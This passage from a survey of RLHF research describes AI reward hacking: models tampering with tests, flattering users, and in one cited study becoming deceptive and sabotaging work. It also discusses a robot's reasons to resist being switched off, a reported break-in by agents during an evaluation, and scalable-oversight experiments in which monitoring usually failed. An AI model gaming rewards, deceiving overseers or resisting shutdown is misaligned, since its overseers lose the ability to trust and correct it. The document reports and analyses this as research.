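Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with another reward model. They took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, treated its scores as the truth, and called it the gold reward model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred, and trained smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels. These smaller models, the proxies, had the same role as the reward model in RLHF. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and graded its answers with the gold model, which took no human time.

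"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" tests two ways of optimising against a proxy reward model. The first is reinforcement learning, run without a KL penalty in the main experiments. The second is best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers to a question and the one the proxy scores highest is kept. Best-of-n doesn't train the policy, but choosing among more answers still moves the output further from what the policy would normally produce. The KL divergence is exactly ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.4 for ten answers, 5.9 for a thousand and 10 for 60,000.

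Let d be the square root of the divergence, and set the gold score of the original policy to zero. Two simple formulas then describe how the gold score changes:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b log d)

In both formulas, a measures how quickly optimisation improves results at first, and b measures how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that improvement. Their values depend on the optimisation method and the reward model. The table uses the best-of-n formula with a = 1 and b = 0.1, which are round numbers for illustration, not values from the paper.

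| d | Divergence (d²) | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 9 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 49 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 100 | 0 |
| 12 | 144 | −2.4 |

The gold score peaks at 2.5 when d = 5, where the slope, 1 − 0.2d, equals zero. At d = 10 all the benefit is gone, and beyond that the policy does worse than it did before optimisation. In general the peak is at d = a/(2b), so halving b doubles both the distance to the peak and its height. With these numbers, reaching the peak would require sampling about 200 billion answers to every question.

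For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1), using natural logarithms. The same a and b would place it at about 8,100, which shows only that the coefficients don't carry over from one method to the other. With the same a but b = 0.5, the score peaks at d = 2.7 and returns to zero at d = 7.4.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to a thousand answers, and it then predicted well what happened in an experiment with up to 60,000. They chose both this formula and the one for reinforcement learning because they fitted the data, and did not derive either from a theory. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right for very small d, where it implies an infinitely steep slope.

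Larger proxies had a smaller b, which fell smoothly enough to predict from the number of parameters. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 the proxies did hardly better than guessing. Training on the same data four times did not change the gold score, while four times as much new data raised it substantially. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same divergence, with about the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who worries that a more capable policy will automatically find more loopholes, but the experiment compared only two sizes.

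### What the curves say about the four kinds

Gao and colleagues concluded from the falling gold score that regressional effects alone couldn't explain the result. If the proxy's errors were only well-behaved random noise, the gold score would have kept rising with the proxy score, though more slowly. They attributed the shortfall in the early, rising part of the curve to regressional effects, and most of the later decline, represented by b, to extremal ones. On this reading, a larger reward model has a smaller b because it handles unfamiliar text better. Causal effects would look much like regressional ones in this experiment. Gao and colleagues didn't expect adversarial effects, because the policies weren't capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

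Gao and colleagues also used the formula to estimate how much the older remedy, collecting fresh comparisons during training, should help. If developers divide the distance d into k equal stages and train a new reward model for each, the final gold score increases by b × d × log k, assuming that a and b stay the same and the distances add up. With a = 1, b = 0.5 and d = 5, a single reward model would give a gold score of about 1.0, and four in succession about 4.4. The early losses represented by a remain, because each new model makes random errors. They did not test this calculation experimentally, and they expected it to fail if the stages became too short.

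The KL penalty was less effective. It raised the proxy score at any given divergence but not the gold score, which depended only on how far the policy had moved. The penalty therefore had the same effect as ending training sooner. Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings.

They also briefly mention a more general reason to doubt that limiting divergence is enough, which is that a very small but well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal. Suppose the original model gives some useless answer once in a million times and the reward model mistakenly scores it at a million points. A policy that gives this answer once in a thousand times has a KL divergence from the original of only about 0.006, so the penalty is tiny, yet its average predicted reward is about 1,000 higher. The KL penalty relies on such extreme errors being rare, which they may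 be in practice. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) cites a paper on this weakness whose title begins "Catastrophic Goodhart".

### From falling scores to catastrophe

Gao and colleagues come closest to the forum claim in one sentence about extremal effects, which says that in the limit of optimisation the b term results in "an unbounded loss of utility". They compare their setting with a theoretical result by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, in which a proxy that omits some relevant features can, under certain conditions, cause unlimited loss whatever the method of optimisation. "Value is Fragile" also concerns a proxy that leaves something out, but the paper doesn't mention it, so this report rates the fragility argument as present without citation. The related-work section does cite Cotra's post and a report by Joseph Carlsmith in passing, for the view that misaligned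 AI could be catastrophic, but it doesn't connect that view to the curves.

Someone who already agrees with Yudkowsky can find real support in these results. The gold score fell even under very favourable conditions, with perfectly consistent training answers, no adversary, and a proxy built on the same kind of network as the gold model. The formulas also imply that a better reward model delays the fall without preventing it. With a = 1, cutting b from 0.1 to 0.01 moves the best-of-n peak from d = 5 to d = 50, but beyond the peak the score still falls without limit.

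The effect also appears beyond one laboratory's set-up. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found it across a wide range of environments. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied newer methods that train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Using GPT-4's verdicts as a proxy for the truth, it found that the reinforcement learning formula fitted those methods too. Correcting for length didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse.

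The decline may not be gradual. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) points out that reward hacking can appear suddenly, and describes an earlier study in which optimising deliberately imperfect rewards led to hacking in five of nine settings. Gao and colleagues note that the same study found abrupt transitions in some environments.

However, "unbounded" describes the formula better than the experiment. Best-of-n can only choose among answers that the original policy might have written, so the true score can't fall below that of the worst such answer. The gold score is itself the output of a neural network, scaled to have a variance of one, and a very low score means a bad answer to a question. Nobody has shown that the formulas hold far beyond the range in which Gao and colleagues fitted them.

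The results also show less sensitivity to error than the word "fragile" suggests. In the best-of-n formula, the loss at a fixed distance d is b × d², so halving the error term b halves the loss. At d = 10, the gold score is 0 with b = 0.1, 5 with b = 0.05 and 9 with b = 0.01. Small errors therefore do little damage if the optimisation stops at some point, and become ruinous only if it never stops.

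Much depends on whether anyone can stop the optimisation. A chatbot's developers can plot the curve and stop at the peak if they have an independent measure of quality. Yudkowsky was describing a system with control of the future, which nobody could switch off at that point. The experiments contain no such system and don't show whether one would arise. Gao and colleagues warn that their scaling laws may break down once systems are capable enough for adversarial effects, which might well be the most important kind.

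The gold model also differs from human values. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up ignores any mismatch between raters' answers and what people really intend, citing Armstrong and Mindermann's paper on this point. The results therefore make RLHF as a whole look better than it is. The experiments also can't test Yudkowsky's view that human values have many indispensable parts.

The sampled papers took up the phenomenon and, by 2022, the forum's names for its varieties. The claim that it ends in catastrophe appears in them only as a phrase about a limit and two citations. The curves are good evidence that optimisation amplifies the errors in a learned reward, but weak evidence that people would lose everything they value as a result, because that conclusion rests mostly on assumptions about power and control that no experiment in the sample examined.

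### Reward hacking in 2025 and 2026

Researchers haven't solved the problem. The best-known case in a deployed product is probably the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. By then models were also learning from tasks that a program can mark automatically, such as writing code that has to pass a set of tests. A model can cheat on these tasks by tampering with the tests or by writing code that passes them without doing the job. This kind of reward hacking doesn't involve a learned model of human preferences, so better raters wouldn't prevent it.

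Theorists are still working on questions that Gao and colleagues left open. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) calls their experiment the closest empirical precedent for its own work, but notes that they varied the number of comparisons without finding an explicit law for its effect. The paper treats the amount of preference data and how far the policy moves as separate budgets, and describes accurate scaling laws as an eventual goal. The forum taxonomy has also become an ordinary academic source. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites both Manheim and Garrabrant's paper and the reward modelling plan of Leike and colleagues.

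*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) belongs to a line of work that tries to change a model's behaviour by altering its internal representations instead of its reward. It cites *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), in which Anthropic researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks from their own production training. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also became more likely to deceive people and sabotage work in situations unrelated to the original tasks. The model was experimental, and the researchers had made cheating easy to discover. Still, the harm came from what the model learned by exploiting the score, rather than from a score drifting past its peak, as in the 2022 curves.

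## From human values to user intentions and assisted evaluation

The arguments about identifiability, human mistakes and over-optimisation all assumed a machine that has to learn what people value. Over the same years, the RLHF papers came to describe a narrower task, and by 2022 their goal was a system that does what its user intends. For work that people can't judge on their own, the papers proposed having AI help them judge it.

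### What the papers set out to do

In the introduction to their 2017 paper, Christiano and colleagues hoped to communicate "our actual objectives" to AI agents, and in the conclusion they looked ahead to systems that serve complex human values. Their method and experiments had a much smaller aim. The agent only had to produce behaviour "preferred by the human" while asking her as few questions as possible. Most of the raters were contractors who worked from a description of one or two sentences, so the objectives they conveyed were largely the researchers' own.

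A year later, Leike and colleagues explicitly adopted the smaller aim, defining the alignment problem as creating agents that "behave in accordance with the user's intentions". They also lowered the standard for success. They wanted a "minimal viable product", and it would be enough to say with confidence that new systems were more aligned than the current ones. They compared this to physicists flying people to the moon without unifying gravity with the other forces.

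In 2021 Askell and colleagues at Anthropic wanted a general text assistant to be "helpful, honest, and harmless". Harmlessness covers people other than the user, so an assistant that writes a threatening letter on request fails this standard even though it follows its user's intentions. In the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues combined this standard with Leike and colleagues' aim of following the user's intentions. They counted staying truthful and avoiding harm among the user's unstated intentions, and used Anthropic's three adjectives to explain what this meant. The combination is slightly awkward, because someone who asks for a threatening letter has no unstated wish to avoid harm.

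| Paper | Stated aim | Whose wishes count |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Communicate "our actual objectives" to agents | The person comparing clips |
| Leike and colleagues | Behaviour "in accordance with the user's intentions" | A single user |
| Askell and colleagues | An assistant that is "helpful, honest, and harmless" | The user, and anyone the assistant might harm |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Following the user's intentions, stated and unstated | In practice, mostly raters and researchers |

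### Two essays on smaller aims

Forum readers would have recognised this smaller aim from *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, the old Christiano essay that Shah reprinted in the 2018 series. It described a range of things that "learning what I want" could mean. At the ambitious end, a system learns someone's preferences about the very long term well enough to keep pursuing them if she died tomorrow. At the narrow end, it learns that she wants an appointment on Tuesday and doesn't want to inconvenience anyone. A narrow system doesn't pursue short-term goals wildly different from hers for the sake of her deeper values, though it may correct mistakes she would recognise as such.

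Paul Christiano's 2018 essay *Clarifying "AI alignment"* shifted the emphasis from what a system knows to what it is trying to do. It defines an AI as aligned with a person if the AI is trying to do what she wants it to do. An aligned AI can still make mistakes of competence, such as bringing her tea because it wrongly believes she prefers tea. This definition considerably changes how much weight the value learning arguments carry, because a machine that can't identify someone's values exactly has a gap in its knowledge, and if it is trying to help, it has a reason to ask her.

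Leike and colleagues use a definition close to this one but stricter. It applies to behaviour, so the robot with the wrong drink fails, however good its motives. The narrow aim appears in both their paper and the 2017 paper, without a citation to either essay. The 2017 paper came out too early to cite the second essay, but its omission of the first is a little odd, since Christiano wrote that essay and co-authored the paper.

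### Whose preferences count

A user's intentions are a smaller target than human values partly because there is only one user. Leike and colleagues used the phrase "preference payload" for the questions of whose preferences an agent should follow, how to combine different people's preferences, and when the agent should disobey. They called these questions obviously important but put them outside their paper's scope. They claimed their approach was neutral between ethical theories and between legal or social systems, provided that people could supply enough feedback, though the payload might affect how much was needed.

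This is plausible for one user. But the language models that came out of this research learned from many raters and went to many users, and the comparison formula has no separate term for disagreement between raters. Suppose that 60 out of 100 raters firmly prefer answer A and 40 firmly prefer answer B. The formula gives A a lead of ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41, the same lead it would give if one undecided person chose A 60% of the time. Training then pushes the policy towards giving everybody A. The data look the same even if the 60 hardly care and the 40 care a great deal, because a comparison records which answer someone chose and not how much it mattered to them. Training therefore settles the payload question without anyone deliberately choosing the answer.

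Ouyang and colleagues returned to the question in 2022 and answered it descriptively. Their procedure aligned the model with the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly raters and researchers, "rather than any broader notion of 'human values'". OpenAI's customers also had some influence because they had written many of the prompts. None of these groups is a fair sample of the people a language model affects. Ouyang and colleagues described this with unusual frankness and explicitly gave up the ambitious aim, but they didn't say who ought to be in the group.

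The philosopher Iason Gabriel, who worked at DeepMind and gave Leike and colleagues feedback on their draft, took up that question in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He pointed out that "aligned" could mean aligned with a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, or interests, or with moral values, and that these can conflict. Each of these six targets could call for a different reply if, for example, a man who has stopped drinking asks for a cocktail recipe. His instruction is clear, and he may intend the recipe for guests. If he is about to relapse, he prefers to have the recipe tonight but probably would not on reflection, and it is bad for him.

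Gabriel looked for principles of alignment that people could accept as fair even though they disagree about morality and will go on disagreeing. He didn't think the task was to find the true moral theory and install it. He considered what different moral traditions already agree on, what people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society, and methods of combining votes. In this framing, following the user's intention is one option among several and needs an argument, but the technical papers mostly treat it as the obvious reading of the problem.

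### A study of 94 papers

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, asked how widespread this habit is. They started from four highly cited papers, all among the fourteen sampled here: the 2017 paper, Askell and colleagues, the April 2022 paper by Bai and colleagues, and Ouyang and colleagues. They collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite these four, ranked them by citations, and discarded those that mention value alignment only in passing, which left 94. Five of the authors then answered thirteen questions about each paper, with two readers per paper. Some of the main results are below, with two measures of how far the readers agreed. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 when readers agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance.

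| Finding | Share of papers | Readers' agreement | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not define or describe values | 79% | 75% | 0.25 |
| Treats values as measurable | 90% | 89% | 0.27 |
| Uses preferences as a stand-in for values | 82% | 86% | 0.37 |
| Uses utility maximisation | 87% | 84% | 0.43 |
| Names no particular group whose values should count | 91% | 80% | 0.22 |
| Treats values as fixed | 53% | 51% | 0.20 |
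| Describes values only thinly, without social context | 66% | 53% | 0.07 |

The first five results are believable but less certain than the percentages suggest. Alpha comes out low when nearly every paper gets the same answer, which partly happened here, so raw agreement may be the better guide. The last two results are weak on either measure. Smart and colleagues say that their readers agreed about 85% of the time on average, but the fifteen rates in their table average 70%. They also report that 29 of the 94 papers gave the number of raters, and that 77% of the papers with human raters did not. Both can't be right, because the remaining 23% would be at most about 22 papers. They acknowledge that their questions leave room for judgment and don't claim to have run an objective survey.

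The choice of papers also matters, because work that cites the founding papers of RLHF will contain a lot about preferences and reward maximisation, which are what RLHF consists of. Smart and colleagues say that the figure for utility maximisation isn't surprising. The 79% is more informative, because they had already removed the papers that weren't really about values.

Their own explanation is that the field took its picture of people from economics, where choices reveal preferences and preferences have a numerical scale. They cite Leike and colleagues' claim of neutrality as an example of treating values as universal. But the forum writers had worked with much the same picture. Armstrong, with his planner and reward, and Shah, in defining ambitious value learning, both assumed that a function could represent what someone wants. The forum writers were pessimistic about finding that function,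 but these critics doubt that it exists.

### Judging and doing

The forum idea that most influenced the papers is that AI systems might help people evaluate work they can't evaluate alone. This is useful only if evaluating work is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues stated this as Assumption 2, writing that for many tasks "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior".

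"Easier" could mean requiring less labour or fewer insights, or it could have a meaning closer to the one in computer science. Suppose someone wants a round trip that visits each of 20 towns once, using only roads that exist. Checking a proposed route takes 20 looks at the map. But there are about 61 quadrillion possible orders, and for every known method of finding a valid route, the worst-case time grows exponentially with the number of towns. Computer scientists widely believe, but have not proved, that a large class of problems has solutions that are much faster to check than to find. Leike and colleagues take this as support for Assumption 2, and credit the analogy to the paper that introduced debate.

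If the assumption holds, the division of labour in RLHF makes sense. A person watching a game of Go can see who won without knowing which moves decided it, and the learning algorithm works out the moves. Methods in which she demonstrates the task or rates each action require her to know which moves are good.

Leike and colleagues give one exception to the assumption that judging an answer is easier than producing one. Answering a yes-or-no question is no harder than judging the answer, since the judge has to know which is right. They think the assumption holds again if the user also wants an explanation, because checking an explanation is usually easier than producing one. That seems right for a mathematical proof, but it's less clear for an explanation of why a company should reorganise, where a bad argument can be convincing and there is no clear standard to check it against.

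The analogy with the 20 towns has a similar limit. A checker can tell whether a finished route visits every town by looking at the route alone, but many outcomes can't be checked this way. For example, hiding a flaw in a long program may be easier than finding it. The paper lists other cases that an unaided judge can't evaluate, such as machine code, a company's computer network, a folded protein, and a new gene whose effects on an ecosystem appear years later. The proposals for helping the judge are meant for these cases.

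### Three ways to help a judge

Recursive reward modelling is the proposal Leike and colleagues made themselves. Their example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel for every comparison would be far too slow, so the user starts with smaller jobs:

1. She trains helpers to summarise a plot, check spelling and grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. Most educated people can judge this work without assistance.
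2. The novelist writes a draft, and the helpers report on it.
3. She uses their reports to evaluate the draft, and a reward model learns from her evaluations.
4. The novelist trains against that reward model. Once it is good enough, it can help her judge something harder still.

Together, the helpers have to check everything that matters. If none of them checks whether the plot comes from somebody else's book, training does nothing to discourage plagiarism. Leike and colleagues hoped that another agent could point out what was missing from the list of checks.

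They also asked whether errors would accumulate but left the question open. Suppose each level of helpers is reliable 95% of the time, mistakes are independent, and any mistake spoils the final judgment. Five levels would then give a sound result 77% of the time, and ten levels 60%. But if helpers catch each other's mistakes, reliability could hold steady or even improve. The scheme depends on which of these happens, and that can't be determined by argument alone.

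Christiano's iterated amplification breaks the reasoning behind an answer into smaller questions. Leike and colleagues illustrate a version of it with the question of how many pineapples there are in Denmark. An expert splits this into three smaller questions, about the population, how many pineapples a Dane eats in a year, and how long shops and households keep them. Copies of an AI model answer these, and the expert combines the answers. With illustrative figures of 6 million people, one pineapple each per year and a week in storage, she gets 6,000,000 / 52, or about 115,000. A new model then learns to give such answers without splitting the question. In the next round, copies of this better model help the expert, so she can attempt harder questions. If every question splits into three, after four rounds a single answer replaces a tree with 81 small questions at the bottom.

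Leike and colleagues describe recursive reward modelling as an instance of amplification in which people judge results instead of supplying the reasoning. They thought copying an expert's steps might be easier to understand and trust, but might take too many resources to be competitive.

Debate uses a second AI system as an opponent. In an example from the 2018 paper by Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei, a person asks where to go on holiday. One system proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The person may have known nothing about passports, but can now base the decision on one checkable fact. Training rewards the system that the person declares the winner, which encourages each to expose the other's errors.

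The paper tested this on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a simple classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. When two systems that could see the whole image argued by choosing which pixels to reveal, the judge's accuracy rose from 59% to 89%. The revealed pixels were always accurate, though, whereas people can lie. Leike and colleagues called the result promising and asked whether telling the truth remains easier than lying when facts are hard to check, and whether people can fairly judge debaters more persuasive than themselves.

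On the four-grade scale, this part of the forum literature clearly counts as engaged with. Leike and colleagues compare their plan with amplification and debate, state what each assumes, and build on amplification. They also credit the research agenda by Jessica Taylor and others at MIRI, and name its "informed oversight", meaning systems that help to explain outcomes, among the proposals closest to their own.

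### Tests of assisted judging

Wu and colleagues tested a form of this at OpenAI in 2021, with summaries of whole books. A model summarised short passages, then summarised the summaries, and so on until one summary remained. If the model reduces any text to a tenth of its length, a book of 100,000 words, split into fifty passages of 2,000 words, becomes 10,000 words of summary. Five more summaries reduce these to 1,000 words, and a last one reduces those to 100. A rater who compares summaries at any stage has to read at most 2,000 words of the text being summarised, instead of the whole book.

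The researchers then tested the model on 40 popular books from 2020, recent enough that it was unlikely to have seen them in training, and asked people who had read the books to rate the summaries. On a seven-point scale, about 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, roughly the level of human-written ones, and about 15% scored 5. The method worked in that people trained a model on a task they didn't have time to judge directly, but most of the summaries were well below human quality. They often read like lists of disconnected events. One would expect this from splitting up the work, since someone rating a single passage can't see what holds the book together.

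Saunders and colleagues, also at OpenAI, tested the helper directly in 2022. They trained models to write critiques of summaries and found that people spotted about 50% more flaws with the critiques than without them. The critiques helped with summaries written by models and by people, including some that people had made misleading on purpose. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques. The measurements also suggested that even large models have relevant knowledge that they leave out of their critiques, and a judge who relies on them won't know what is missing. Finding more flaws also doesn't necessarily mean judging better, because a long list of small faults could distract someone from the one that matters.

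Neither experiment covers more than one or two rungs of the ladder. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) estimated how often oversight succeeds when a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. The estimates came from four games between language models, with a gap of 400 Elo points between the first overseer and the final system. In chess, a gap that size means the stronger player takes about 91% of the points. Oversight succeeded 52% of the time in a debate game and between 9% and 14% of the time in the other three, one of which involved finding backdoors in code. The rates were lower still for stronger systems. These results suggest that the ladder won't correct itself automatically, but they aren't forecasts, because no people took part and the figures depend on fitted curves.

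### Why Christiano worked on RLHF

At least one of the inventors of RLHF saw it and assisted judging as parts of one plan. Christiano (2023) wrote in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, a LessWrong post from January of that year, that his basic view had been the same since 2015. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people, perhaps with AI help, evaluate its actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, and to train it on those evaluations. He contrasted this with trying to write down the human utility function. He expected simple versions to run into trouble, because consequences are hard to evaluate and because a system might behave well only until it could overpower its overseers.

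Amplification was one of his remedies for that problem. But before 2017, most machine learning researchers he spoke to, and many alignment researchers, thought training on expensive human judgments was impractical for more mundane reasons. They weren't interested in fixing the deeper problems of a method they didn't expect to work. RLHF was meant to change their minds, and it also provided the tools that more elaborate methods would need. He had hoped for a first amplification prototype with language models around the end of 2018. In the comments, he said he had expected debate and splitting up tasks to start working with a mid-sized version of GPT-3, and had been wrong by about a factor of a hundred.

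In the post, Christiano thought that a lot of older alignment work addressed problems that RLHF already solves and missed the important ways in which it fails. Much of that work, he wrote, is necessary only if RLHF needs far too much human data. This is a fair criticism of proposals for learning from very little feedback, but it doesn't apply to Armstrong's impossibility result or Christiano's own essay on goal inference, which both assume unlimited data.

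In the main objection under the post, one reader argued that ChatGPT owed most of its success to RLHF and had drawn roughly $10 billion of investment into AI, speeding up the technology that safety researchers were worried about. Christiano replied that the chat interface and easy access mattered more, and that training on good example dialogues would have had a very similar effect. After some argument over definitions, he could accept the $10 billion figure if it meant an increase of 2% to 5% in all AI investment. They disagreed mainly about how much a single product changes the course of an industry. Christiano guessed that releasing ChatGPT had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks, and the reader guessed eight to sixteen.

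Another reader worried that RLHF moves a model away from predicting ordinary human text, in ways nobody understands well. Christiano answered that most of the changes people complained of also appear when a model simply learns from examples. But he shared one form of the worry, that a model trained on ratings will probably try to produce whatever people rate highly, and that could include manipulating them.

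### Whether the new aim answers the old arguments

For everyday tasks, following the user's intention largely answers the argument about identifiability. A request for coffee every morning still needs interpreting, since the user may not want any when she is away. But the possible readings differ only slightly, a mistake wastes one cup, and she can correct it the next day. The argument is stronger for larger tasks. When someone asks a system to run her company, her intentions about most of what could happen exist only in the sense that she would form them if asked.

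Assisted judging offers a similar response to the argument about human mistakes. Christiano had said in 2015 that improving on people requires a model of their errors. Amplification and related methods instead help the judge do better and then accept her judgments. If a rater misses a false statement in a summary, a helper can point it out without a theory of why she missed it. This works for mistakes of ignorance, haste and inattention, which probably make up a large share of the total. It's much less convincing for a rater who knows the facts and still prefers the answer that flatters her. Her helpers may have the same fault if they learned from people's ratings.

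It also assumes that what she would conclude with enough help is what she wants. That comes close to defining her values by idealised reflection, an old forum idea with its own difficulties.

Moving to user intentions and assisted evaluation hardly affects the over-optimisation results. A better-informed judge gives the reward model better training data, so training can go further before true quality falls, but a policy can still find outputs that the reward model overrates. Less is at stake each time this happens when the target is a user's intentions rather than human values.

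On the whole, the papers postponed the value learning arguments, and several of their authors said so. Leike and colleagues warned that their research direction was not a plan that would achieve alignment if carried out. Smart and colleagues quote a 2023 paper by Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI, which assumes that researchers needn't settle hard questions about human values before aligning a superhuman research model well enough to avoid the worst catastrophes. Christiano likewise thought the next steps would not require solving the "fundamentally confusing" problems for a long time. In his view, almost all the arguments that the approach must fail apply only to systems that exceed human level by some unknown amount.

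Postponing a problem is reasonable if better tools will be available when it has to be solved, and the researchers who postponed this one expected those tools to include AI systems. But Leike and colleagues also noted that as the AI helpers improve, the user does a smaller share of the judging and leaves the details to systems she has come to trust. If the helpers have misunderstood her by then, she will have difficulty noticing.

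## Forum arguments the papers left out

Five more forum arguments are hard to find in the sampled papers. An argument may be absent because the author openly set it aside, assumed something that made it unnecessary, or was building a system to which it didn't apply. It is fair to say that the author silently dropped an argument only when it is missing without explanation.

### Whether a capable system needs goals

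Because ambitious value learning is so difficult, the middle part of *Value Learning* returns to the arguments for giving an AI system a utility function at all. The usual argument came from coherence theorems, the best known of which is John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's. Suppose someone prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for each swap. She starts with an apple, swaps it for a cherry, swaps that for a banana, and swaps the banana for an apple, which leaves her where she started but three cents poorer. According to the theorem, anyone whose choices avoid this and a few other kinds of inconsistency acts as if she gave every outcome a number and maximised its expected value. A superintelligent system presumably wouldn't let a trader exploit it like this, so it would look to us like a utility maximiser. Forum writers had long argued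 that a maximiser with a slightly wrong utility function would be disastrous.

In December 2018 Shah accepted the theorem but rejected this use of it. Take any policy at all, and write h for everything that has happened so far and a for the next action. Then define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

If a utility function gives a robot one point for each step at which it twitches, a robot that always twitches gets the highest possible score and is therefore a perfect utility maximiser. The same construction works for every possible policy, so calling a system a utility maximiser doesn't rule out any behaviour and can't show that the system is dangerous. The theorem rules out more behaviour if outcomes are snapshots of the world at one moment instead of whole histories, but it doesn't require an AI system to care only about snapshots.

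Shah also used this to limit the claim that values are fragile. Suppose a utility function gives 1 to acceptable histories and 0 to the rest, but mistakenly gives 1 to a history in which Shah needlessly stubs his toe. The worst result of this small error is a sore toe. A catastrophe would require the function to be wrong about something much more general and the system to be pursuing a goal.

Shah's construction had appeared before, and he linked to an example in the plan by Leike and colleagues. They had used it to argue that a correct reward function exists, while Shah wanted to show how little such a function tells us.

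One of the paper's authors pointed out in the comments that the two versions differ slightly. Suppose that twitching at the first step drains the robot's battery, while staying still once lets it twitch for nine more steps. Under Shah's formula, twitching immediately scores 1 and waiting scores 9, so a robot that always twitches isn't maximising its score. The paper's version avoids this by giving no points from the first step at which the robot doesn't twitch. Shah agreed, and said he had been assuming that the robot runs forever.

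Leike and colleagues' paper therefore contains the first half of the argument, but no paper in the sample includes its conclusion, that a capable system might not need goals. Leike and colleagues come closest in their survey of alternatives, where they consider an agent that maximises only its immediate reward. Such an agent has no reason to make long-term plans and might avoid some of the problems on their list. They object that the user would then have to know which single actions lead to good results, and that the agent would perform worse.

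The best reason for leaving the argument out is that the papers never relied on the theorem. They trained agents to maximise a reward because reinforcement learning worked, and Shah had said that his argument doesn't remove the problems of explicit reward maximisers. The argument was also irrelevant to the trained systems because they played a game until it ended or wrote a passage and stopped.

Forum writers have continued to debate whether coherence arguments imply goal-directed behavior. Shah concluded his posts on the subject with *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* (2019). A reply called *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepted his logic but said it missed an important connection between goals and the theorem behind the coherence arguments. Grace made a similar case in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). Shah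 answered such critics that the argument works if one assumes that the agent cares about something fairly simple, but that this assumes the goals instead of deriving them. He did become more inclined to expect goal-directed systems, because deep reinforcement learning had come to seem to him a more plausible route to general AI.

The dispute resumed in 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. Yudkowsky commented under Shah's essay that grading results during training would eliminate contrived preferences like the twitching robot's. Another commenter replied that this was a good argument about how companies train AI systems, but that the theorem doesn't supply it. The reply seems right, and it makes Shah's point less reassuring than it was in 2018, since developers now train models on long tasks and grade the outcome.

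### Uncertainty as a reason to defer

Shah placed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning somewhere between having a goal and not having one, because the robot pursues someone else's goal without fully knowing what it is. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell proposed the framework in 2016. The human and the robot are both rewarded according to the human's reward function, which she knows but the robot can only guess at. Both therefore benefit when the robot learns what she wants, which gives her a reason to teach it.

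A year later the same four researchers used a simpler game to argue that this uncertainty could make a robot willing to let people switch it off. The robot has a plan and can carry it out at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide. Suppose the plan is worth 10 to the human if it is good and −10 if it is bad, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot thinks the plan is 60% likely to be good, acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If it waits, the human approves a good plan and stops a bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The table adds the case of a human who decides wrongly 10% of the time.

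| Robot's confidence in the plan | Act at once | Wait for someone who never errs | Wait for someone who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

With these stakes, the robot should wait only if the human is less likely to be wrong than it is. A robot that is certain gains nothing by waiting, and it does better to ignore people if they sometimes make mistakes. Yudkowsky raised a related objection, which he called the problem of fully updated deference. He argued that once the robot has learned everything it can from people, it has no reason to let them stop it, even if its original range of guesses didn't include the truth.

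Christiano and colleagues wrote in 2017 that their method could be seen as an instance of the cooperative framework, but their agent is not uncertain in this way. They put their reward models' predictions on a common scale, averaged them, and trained the policy to maximise the average. If three models score one piece of behaviour at 3, 3 and −3, the policy receives a reward of 1. If all three score another at 0.9, it receives 0.9. Training therefore favours the first, even though one model scores it very low. The software treats disagreement between the models as uncertainty, but uses it only to choose which clips to show people.

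The robot in the off-switch game also maximises an average, so averaging isn't a mistake in itself. But that robot can choose to wait for an answer and then act on it. In the 2017 set-up, the policy can't ask questions, and another part of the program sends them out on its own schedule. The set-up therefore resembles the framework but lacks the part that would make an agent defer, and the paper doesn't mention this.

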